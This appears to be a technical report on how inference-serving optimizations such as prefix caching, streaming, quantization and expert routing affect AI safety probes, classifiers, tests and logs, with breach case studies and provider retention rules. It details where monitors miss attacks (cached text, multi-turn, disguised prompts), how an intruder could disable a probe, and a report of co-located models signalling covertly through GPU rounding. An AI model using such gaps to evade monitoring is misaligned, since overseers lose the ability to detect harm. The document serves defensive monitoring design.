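| What the probe uses | Effect of a cache hit | What to store with the cached text |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | None | Nothing |
| Average score over the prompt | Cached tokens are missing | Total score and number of tokens |
| Highest score in the prompt | A high score in the cached part is missing | Highest score so far |
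| Weighted average over the prompt | Cached tokens are missing | Average and total weight so far |
| New tokens in the answer | None | Nothing |

Using only last-token monitors would avoid the problem but could make detection worse. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that last-token probes caught most plainly harmful prompts but missed many adversarial ones whose earlier tokens contained detectable signs of harm. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* also reports that last-token probes did worse than probes that combined evidence from the whole text.

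Storing scores preserves more evidence at little cost. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so its score remains valid, apart from small rounding differences, for every request that reuses the same opening. Some probes use attention to give more weight to important tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how to update such an average one token at a time:

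new average = *A* + *β* (*v* − *A*), where *β* = *u* / (*Z* + *u*)

Here *A* is the average so far, *Z* is the total weight so far, and *v* and *u* are the new token's score and weight. Kramár and colleagues developed this update to follow text as it grows, but *A* and *Z* would also let a probe resume after a cached opening.

Suppose 9,000 cached tokens have an average score of −2 and a weight of 1 each. One new token has a score of 8 and a weight of 1,000, so its share of the total weight, *β*, is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. The new average is −2 + 0.1 × (8 − (−2)) = −1. If the probe's alarm threshold is zero, it correctly raises no alarm. Without the stored numbers, the probe would score only the new token, get 8 and raise a false alarm. If the high score were in the cached part, the probe could miss the harm instead.

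A probe with ten such averages would store 20 numbers, or 80 bytes at four bytes each. That is negligible next to the 2 megabytes that 16 tokens of KV cache occupy in the example model. The operator would have to discard the stored scores whenever the probe or model changed.

Storing the hidden states themselves would let a new probe score old text, but it takes far more memory. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms puts the size at 268 megabytes for about 8,000 tokens at four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, a quarter of the KV cache for the same text in the earlier 32-layer example. The probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested performed best when they used every layer, but keeping all 32 layers would take about 2.1 gigabytes, twice as much as the KV cache.

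Software for storing hidden states already exists, though it wasn't built for safety monitoring. Schmitt-Ulms describes a system that produces training data for speculative decoding. It keeps hidden states in the same kind of paged memory as the KV cache, so prefix caching still works. vLLM's *Prefix caching* describes a related design that keeps extra data in ordinary memory and finds it by the same block number as the KV cache. A safety team could adapt either one, but would have to protect the stored data as carefully as the prompts.

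The remaining option is to process the whole prompt again, which cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2 in ProbeX's tests. An operator could limit this to suspicious requests or a random sample.

The way an engine exposes hidden states can also slow it down. Engines speed up decoding by recording a fixed sequence of processor operations and replaying it. The usual tool for reading hidden states disables this replay, which increased the time per token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang when ProbeX ran one request at a time. Including the reading step in the recorded sequence removed almost all of the slowdown.

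### Checks while the answer is streaming

A provider can finish checking a prompt before the model produces its first token, but it has to check a streamed answer while the user is reading it.

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked both prompts and answers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

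The newer system that Cunningham and colleagues describe works in stages:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes, using a running average so that one unusual token does not trigger an alarm.
2. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

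Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the classifier. The flagged exchanges include correct detections, so the system would wrongly refuse at most 0.05% of traffic.

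The table compares Anthropic's systems. The cost column covers only the safeguards and sets the older design at 100%. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
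| One classifier for both | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newest system's savings are clearer than its improvement in detection. If the older design still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add about 0.8%. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They also found no single method that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions.

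Training a probe for streaming is difficult because the label describes the whole exchange. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences before one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening near 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless. They also average scores over 16 tokens during training. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar aim by requiring several tokens to support an alarm, because a single sensitive term often appears in a harmless context.

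A classifier that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but lets more text reach the user. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. A harmful answer stopped near the end could already have revealed most of its content.

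A provider could address this by holding back the most recent tokens. At 25 milliseconds per token, a 16-token buffer would delay the text by an estimated 0.4 seconds without slowing the rest of the stream. The buffer would also have to cover the time the larger classifier needs.

Google DeepMind's probes avoid the streaming problem by checking only inputs, but Kramár and colleagues note that this prevents them from detecting harm that first appears in an answer. Their work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

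| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks in automatically disguised prompts | 42.5% | 20.7% |

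The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Sending only uncertain cases to Flash gave a slightly lower overall error than sending every case, and cost about one-fiftieth as much. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

Missing cached tokens can also cause a probe to miss attacks in long prompts. A simple probe that averaged scores over the prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage had little effect on the average. The selected probe instead used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. If the harmful passage is in the cache and the operator has not stored its score, the probe loses that evidence. The same applies to attacks spread over several turns, because the earlier turns usually come from the cache.

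### Tests under different settings

Prefix caching, like a change in batch size, can change an answer through rounding. The engine may have computed the cached keys and values one token at a time during decode, but without the cache it would recompute them for many tokens at once.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of caching on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns, with about ten requests per task. The model always chose the most likely token and handled one request at a time, so neither random sampling nor other users' requests could affect the results. Repeated runs gave identical answers in all ten configurations with caching off, but many runs took a different course with caching on.

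How often caching changed a run depended on quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the engine llama.cpp, caching changed 36.2% of runs at 16 bits and 75.0% at 4 bits. Those figures came from one order of tasks, and the averages over ten random orders, with a second cache turned off, were 37.4% and 82.5%. A run counted as changed if even one token differed, so many changes may have been harmless.

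Caching is more likely to change the result of a longer task. On single math problems at 16 bits, it changed 3.5% of answers. If each of ten requests independently had a 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of runs would change (1 − 0.965<sup>10</sup>), which is close to the measured rate. The formula is only a rough guide, since it would predict almost 100% at 4 bits.

Most of the additional changes at 4 bits came from the way llama.cpp calculates with compressed weights. When the researchers converted the same weights back to a 16-bit format, caching changed 33.4% of runs. They did not test whether the same increase occurs on other engines, but caching also changed answers on vLLM at 16 bits.

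These changes did not detectably alter overall accuracy on the math problems. Across 1,300 comparisons, 13 answers were correct only with the cache and seven only without it, a net difference of 0.46 percentage points in favor of caching. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The models solved at most 18.8% of the tool-use tasks, too few to show whether caching affects accuracy on them. *Same Request, Different Answer* also cites a vLLM bug report in which accuracy fell from about 78% to 60%, so a faulty cache can lower overall accuracy as well as change individual answers.

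The overall pass rate on a safety test may therefore carry over to the live service even if some individual results do not. In the math tests, about 1.5% of answers switched between right and wrong. At that rate, about 15 verdicts would change in a safety test of 1,000 prompts. This figure is only an illustration, because the study did not measure refusals or harmful answers.

Rare failures are the bigger concern. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer in 10% of the cache states that occur in practice. One test would miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten tests under independently chosen states would still miss it 35% of the time. Engineers have the same difficulty reproducing a reported failure. Llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations. Repeating the workload changed 31 of 80 runs when this cache was on, but only one when it was off. When the researchers restored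 the cache to a known state before each request, the answers repeated exactly.

A provider should therefore run safety tests with the same engine version, number format and cache settings that customers get, and with both empty and filled caches. Turning prefix caching off makes results easier to repeat, but it tripled the average time per request in the study, and customers may never use that configuration.

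Providers that use speculative decoding should also turn it on during safety tests, but only if it takes a form that can change the main model's probabilities, such as Medusa or Hydra with random sampling. Suppose the main model would begin a refusal 80% of the time and the method that proposes tokens would begin one 50% of the time. If the engine accepts any proposal to which the main model gives at least a 10% chance, it accepts both the refusal and the alternative, and refusals fall from 80% to 50%. This example is calculated from the acceptance rule and is not a measured safety result.

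Quantization can also affect the monitor. ProbeX found that its probes kept working under four common 8-bit and 4-bit quantization methods, but cruder rounding of weights to 4 bits reduced the AUC of a probe for private information by 0.23. A simple check detected every such failure without new labeled examples, although ProbeX tested the check on the same data used to devise it. Operators should therefore retest their probes whenever they change the number format.

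### Expert routing as a safety signal

Serving data can also help a monitor. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the workload of a mixture-of-experts model to detect harmful prompts without reading them. This is meant to let an outside auditor check a service without receiving its users' conversations.

During prefill, RouteScan records how many processor threads work on each expert. On the OLMoE model, this number rose in direct proportion to the number of tokens the expert received. RouteScan then calculates each expert's share of the work in its layer:

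share = threads for one expert / threads for all experts in the layer

A linear classifier uses these shares, along with measures of how evenly the work is spread, to estimate the risk. Lv and colleagues trained it on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on another left out of training. Across four open models and two types of graphics processor, the AUC was between 0.919 and 0.999. With a fixed threshold, accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%.

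These results probably overstate how well the method would work on real traffic. Lv and colleagues made the harmless prompts by replacing the harmful words in the dangerous ones. This controls for sentence structure, but the classifier may have learned to recognize certain words or subjects instead of harmful intent. Ordinary requests are also far more varied and mostly harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier correctly labeled 90% of both harmful and harmless requests, fewer than 1% of the requests it flagged would be harmful.

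Caching and batching, two common serving optimizations, would also remove some of this data or mix it across users. The experts do not process cached tokens again, so a harmful request in the cached part of a prompt adds nothing to the counts. If the engine processes several users' prompts in one batch, each expert's count combines their tokens. Lv and colleagues report no tests with either optimization. An operator could store the counts for cached text and add them to the new ones, and count each user's tokens separately, but both would require changing the engine.

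RouteScan also works only on prompts, so it cannot detect harm that first appears in an answer. Its privacy protection is partial. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct invented medical prompts from the recorded workloads and recovered no exact names, dates or conditions, but they could still distinguish cancer-related prompts from others with an AUC of 0.746 on types of prompt absent from the training data. Ding and colleagues could often infer specific illnesses from similar counts. Counts for small blocks of cached text would probably reveal more than totals for a whole prompt, so using them to fill in missing data could weaken the privacy that makes the method attractive.

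## Where should safeguards and logs sit in the serving stack?

A safeguard belongs where it has the data it needs and can still stop the answer. No single layer of a serving system offers both for every risk. The gateway has the customer's identity but no record of which cached text the engine reused. The model process has the internal activity that a probe reads, but usually not the customer's identity. Operators therefore need checks at several layers and a log that connects them. The log also creates a risk, because it can expose the prompts that the safeguards protect.

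### What each layer can check

The table follows a request from its arrival to the records it leaves behind. The placements are inferences from how each layer works.

| Layer | Data available | Data missing | Controls that belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customer's identity, full prompt | Cache hits, other requests in the batch, internal activity | Authentication, cache salts, length limits, prompt classifier |
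| Router | Server load, available models, the choice made | Quality of the answer | Check of server settings, record of the choice |
| Cache | Cache keys, length of each hit, owner of each entry | Whether the text is private or harmful | Separation of tenants, expiry, stored monitor scores |
| Scheduler | Batch members, memory pages, cancellations | Meaning of the text | Page ownership, waiting for pending writes |
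| Model process | Hidden states, token probabilities, expert selections | Customer's identity, hidden states for cached text | Probes, limits on access to performance measurements |
| Output stream | Answer text, packet sizes and timing | Internal activity | Answer classifier, short buffer, padding |
| Log store | Records from every layer and many requests | Anything the other layers did not record | Search for misuse across requests, access limits, deletion |

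Some controls need two layers to cooperate. The cache applies a salt, but only the gateway has an authenticated identity to base it on. Since vLLM accepts the salt as part of the request, the gateway should replace any value that the customer sends. Otherwise, someone who learned another tenant's salt could use it to share that tenant's cache. The gateway can compute the value:

salt = keyed hash(secret, tenant ID)

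Each tenant's salt then stays the same every time, so the tenant can reuse its own cached text, but nobody without the secret can work out another tenant's salt.

Length limits also need two checks. The gateway can compare a prompt with the advertised context window, but the Cloudflare leak arose because the prefill machines had too little memory for a full window. The scheduler therefore has to check the prompt again, against the memory of the server that will process it.

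Only the log store can connect separate requests. If someone spreads a harmful task over many conversations, a monitor that reads one exchange at a time may find nothing wrong with any single exchange. The log store is too slow to stop the first answer, but it can help the operator stop later ones.

The gateway is a poor place to keep full prompts because attackers already target it. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion into LiteLLM, a common gateway program. A gateway may hold keys to several model providers, database credentials, routing settings and each tenant's policies, and an intruder who can run commands there may be able to reach all of them. Many applications also send requests through more than one gateway. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that encryption protects a prompt between gateways, but each gateway decrypts it.

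### A log record for one request

Ordinary usage records list the model, time, tokens and cost, which is enough for billing but not for finding out why an answer was wrong. The table shows a proposed record with more detail. Its example is a 10,000-token prompt whose KV cache the engine stores in 64-token pages.

| Part of the record | Example | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Random request ID, keyed hash of the customer's ID | Which records belong together |
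| Model | Model requested, model that answered, version, number format | Fallbacks and misrouting |
| Engine | Name, version, configuration ID | Known bugs |
| Servers | Prefill server 12, decode server 31 | Faults on one machine |
| Prompt | 10,000 tokens received, 1,040 processed | Lost or replaced text |
| Cache | Scope: one tenant; 8,960 tokens reused; no semantic hit | Sharing between users, gaps in monitoring |
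| Memory | 157 pages reserved, 157 filled | Leftover data |
| Batch | 24 requests, batch-invariant mode off | Different answers on a rerun |
| Sampling | Temperature, random seed | Different answers on a rerun |
| Speculative decoding | Method, four tokens proposed per round, 71% accepted | Changed or erratic output |
| Monitor | Version, tokens covered, verdict | Missed harm |
| Release | First text after 0.3 seconds, verdict after 1.2 seconds | Harm that reached the user |
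| Ending | Result at each stage, final status code | Rejected or canceled requests that continued |

The gateway creates the request ID, and every later layer attaches it to its own part of the record.

The record should include the number of tokens the monitor covered, because the verdict is misleading without that number. If a probe processed only the 1,040 new tokens and had no stored scores for the rest, "passed" applies to only about a tenth of the prompt. The record should also distinguish "passed" from "not checked". Otherwise, a crashed monitor will look the same as one that found no problems.

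The release times show how much the user could read before the verdict:

tokens released early = (verdict time − first release time) / time per token

At 25 milliseconds per token, the example gives (1.2 − 0.3) / 0.025 = 36 tokens. If the provider blocks the answer at that point, the user has already received about two sentences.

An investigator can use this record to reconstruct a request's path, but it contains no text. A customer who complains can supply the prompt for a rerun, but a different server load can change the answer unless the server was in batch-invariant mode both times.

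Records at this level of detail take up little storage. At 1 kilobyte per record, a service with 300 million requests a day produces 300 gigabytes of records daily, or 9 terabytes in 30 days. By comparison, the text of one 10,000-token prompt is about 40 kilobytes.

### Finding a leak behind a success code

People outside a provider often cannot tell whether strange text in an answer is another customer's data or something the model invented, because some invented answers look exactly like a leak. hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes this difficulty in an investigation of whether Google's Gemini API leaked prompts between users. The provider can tell the difference only if it recorded how the server assembled the request.

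The Cloudflare leak shows which fields matter. Suppose a customer sent a 700,000-token prompt, and the prefill machine rejected it and passed on a one-token placeholder. The values below follow from the published accounts of the fault, and Cloudflare's own logs may have differed.

| Field | Value during the leak | Would it expose the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Status code | 200 | No |
| Speculative decoding | Probably a normal acceptance rate | No |
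| Monitor's verdict | Probably "passed" | No |
| Prompt and cache | 700,000 tokens received, 1 processed, 0 reused | Yes |
| Memory | 10,938 pages reserved, 1 filled | Yes |
| Result at each stage | Rejected by prefill, completed by decode | Yes |

A simple rule catches the mismatch automatically:

tokens reused + tokens processed = tokens received

In the normal example, 8,960 + 1,040 = 10,000. In the leak, 0 + 1 is 699,999 tokens short of 700,000, and the model read all of those missing tokens from somewhere else. The decode machine can apply the rule before it produces the first token, so the same numbers can be used to stop the answer as well as to explain it later.

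To warn the people whose data leaked, the provider also needs to know which requests last used each unfilled page. At 8 bytes per page number, a list of the pages used by the 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.3 kilobytes, more than the rest of its record, and the list for the 700,000-token prompt takes about 88 kilobytes. An operator could store these lists separately and delete them sooner than the other records.

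A late write, like the one after Ana's canceled request in the earlier example, passes the token test because every page contains data. Detecting it requires logging a number for each assignment of a page. For example, a write is late if it was meant for Ana's assignment 41 but arrived during Ben's assignment 42. The prefill machine has to record when its writes finish, because they bypass the receiving machine's main processor.

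### What intruders can get from logs and caches

A KV cache is nearly as sensitive as the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* shows that someone who obtains the cache and the model's weights can reconstruct what users wrote. Its proposed defense, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cached numbers with secret, reversible operations. This reduced the reconstructions to random noise and, in most cases, added less than 1% to latency.

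Hidden states need the same care. Noor and colleagues describe research that recovers inputs from a model's internal states, including states that outside parties receive under some safety-auditing methods.

An experiment in 2026 showed that attackers target prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports planting decoy secrets in about two million prompts to AI services. Many of the secrets were real Amazon cloud keys tied to empty accounts. Each secret went into only one prompt, so any attempt to use it showed that someone had read that prompt.

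Moore, of the security firm Dragos, found breaches at three providers. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took about 200 keys in a few short periods in late October and captured every request that Dragos sent during them. Some keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's system. If so, a retention setting that takes effect later could not have protected those requests. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a zero-retention flag.

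Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Resellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price and logged the requests. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. An automated visit to a link does not by itself prove that the lab stored the prompt. The evidence is stronger for one prompt, whose link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days later. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

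The method can prove that someone read a prompt but not that nobody did, because a thief may copy text without trying the keys in it. The 200 keys in the largest breach are about 0.01% of the prompts, which is a lower limit on theft and a poor guide to the average risk. Operators can test their own gateway, cache and log store the same way, by sending planted secrets through them.

After the report, OpenRouter removed three providers and took 125 model endpoints off its list of zero-retention options. It said the tests had found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

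NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder used a flaw in the serving engine SGLang to run code on one of the AI company's inference servers and reach other systems from there. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 older agents, including chat histories and logs. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, even those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored Private Chat conversations.

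Given the leaked keys, an easy improvement is to have the gateway remove credentials before it writes anything to a log. A log never needs a working credential, since a keyed hash can show which key a request used. Removing credentials from prompts is harder because they can appear anywhere, including inside pasted code.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Operators can limit this exposure in several ways, and each makes some investigations harder.

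| Approach | Main protection | What remains exposed | Effect on investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata without text | A stolen log contains no prompts | Subjects, habits and some guessable details | Shows the path but not the words |
| Short retention | Less data to steal at any one time | New requests while an intruder is present | Older evidence disappears |
| Restricted access | Fewer employees can read the text | Intruders who take over an authorized account | Slower diagnosis |
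| Confidential computing | The machine's operator cannot read memory | Flaws in the software inside | Fewer debugging tools |

Metadata can reveal a lot if the operator chooses the fields badly. Expert selections can be used to reconstruct the text, and a record of which model was used gives clues about its subject. An ordinary hash also protects a prompt poorly if the prompt is easy to guess. If a form has 500 possible medical conditions and the rest is known, anyone with the hash can hash all 500 versions and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key is stored separately from the hashes.

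Short retention helps most against a thief who copies the log once. If a provider keeps text for *R* days and an intruder stays for *T* days, the intruder can obtain about *R* + *T* days of requests. An intruder who stays a week can obtain about 37 days of text with 30-day retention, eight with one-day retention and seven with none. Even with zero retention, the intruder can read requests as they pass through during that week.

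Investigators need logs to be kept longer. Cloudflare learned of its leak 12 days after launching the model, so logs kept for seven days would no longer have covered the first five. The earliest theft that Dragos found dates from mid-July, and the providers heard about it in November, so even 30-day logs would have been too short. A sensible compromise is to delete text quickly and keep carefully chosen metadata for several months.

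Restricted access to logs works better when it is granted for particular requests rather than the whole store. A customer who reports a strange answer could grant access to that conversation, and the system could record who opened it. Tight rules can make bugs harder to investigate, as Anthropic found when tracing its routing bugs.

Confidential computing runs software in memory that the hardware hides from the rest of the machine and its operator, and lets customers check which software is running. NEAR AI says that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software inside. The engine has to decrypt a prompt to process it, so an intruder who controls the engine can read the prompt.

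Serving optimizations weaken this protection further. *Shadow in the Cache* points out that fast services move the KV cache outside the protected memory because it is large. The cloud provider can then reconstruct prompts from the cache without breaking in. An operator that offers confidential processing has to encrypt or scramble every cache entry that leaves the protected memory, or keep the cache inside and accept a smaller one. The monitors and the logging program also have to run inside, or they will leak the text.

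### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their rules quickly because their most capable models need more monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal.

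In September, after customers objected, Anthropic announced its own alternative to the data retention requirement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists a 30-day requirement for Fable and Mythos versions 5 to 5.2, with the new system as an option for eligible organizations.

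The table combines Anthropic's rules with those in OpenAI's developer documentation. They cover access through the companies' APIs, and consumer apps have different rules.

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, answers and classifier results | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
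| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | No customer text in those logs | Needs approval; some features still store data |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | No customer text in those logs, and no optional storage of answers | Needs approval; some features still store data |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | As above, with automated safety monitoring | Customer must provide storage |
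| OpenAI, Private Retention | Text in encrypted logs | No human review unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag | Staff may review it |
| Anthropic, Legacy Zero Data Retention | No prompts or answers after the response | Excludes Fable and Mythos models unless Anthropic allows it |
| Anthropic, standard terms for Fable and Mythos | Data for 30 days | Required for access |
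| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Sealed safety data goes to the customer's own storage | Eligible organizations only |

OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention on customers who would otherwise have zero retention, after notifying them in writing. Under any retention arrangement, it also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic makes exceptions for flagged content and legal holds. Customers who use Claude through a cloud platform also need to check that platform's settings. Anthropic says the retention change also applies to organizations that use zero retention through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

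Some data can remain after the answer even under "zero retention." OpenAI may keep an encrypted KV cache on the processor's own machine for up to 24 hours, which it lists as a limit on its zero-retention promise. For GPT-5.5, customers cannot ask for a cache that stays only in memory. Anthropic holds the KV cache and its hashes in memory for the cache's lifetime and deletes them promptly afterward. OpenAI's encryption should protect the data on a stolen disk, but the server has to decrypt the cache to use it, so an intruder who controls the server may still be able to read it.

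Storing safety data with the customer reduces what a thief can take from the provider in one break-in, but it could also complicate an investigation. If one customer's text reaches another, the provider may need both customers' cooperation to establish what happened, and each will have seen only its own part of the incident. The provider should therefore keep its own technical record, including page assignments and token counts, even when it keeps no text.

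### Should a monitor share a server with the model?

A probe almost has to run on the same server as the model because its input is so large. If it reads every layer of the 32-layer example model, a 10,000-token prompt produces about 2.6 gigabytes of hidden states. Sending them to another machine would be slow and would create another copy of sensitive data. A probe on the same server can send a few scores instead.

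A text classifier has no such constraint, since the same prompt is only about 40 kilobytes of text. It can run on another server, where a crash, memory fault or intruder on the model's server is less likely to affect it. The intruder at NEAR AI could run code on an inference server. Someone with that kind of access might be able to change a probe's score or switch the probe off, so the provider should not rely on a probe alone.

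Downing (2026), in *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors*, reports a November finding that models on one server can signal to each other, and that the available fixes are off by default. This matters most when the monitor is a language model, because an operator that saves money by running it on the same server as the monitored model can no longer assume that its judgments are independent.

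A safety classifier on separate hardware can still fail along with the model if both depend on the same data. The classifier should receive the prompt from the gateway and the answer from the output stream, so that a fault on the model's server cannot change what it checks. In the Cloudflare leak, such a classifier would have received the customer's real question with an answer about something else. A classifier trained only to detect harm might still have passed the answer, but a simple relevance check could have raised an alarm. The classifier also needs its own cache scope and credentials. If it runs the same engine version as the model, one bug can still disable both.

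A separate monitor adds another machine that handles private text and can fail. If the monitor is available 99.9% of the time, a service with 300 million requests a day cannot check about 300,000 of them. The operator has to decide in advance whether to delay those answers, block them or release them unchecked. For ordinary questions, releasing the answer and checking it later may be reasonable if the operator is allowed to keep the text. For subjects where a single answer could cause serious harm, the output stream should hold the text until the monitor returns a verdict.
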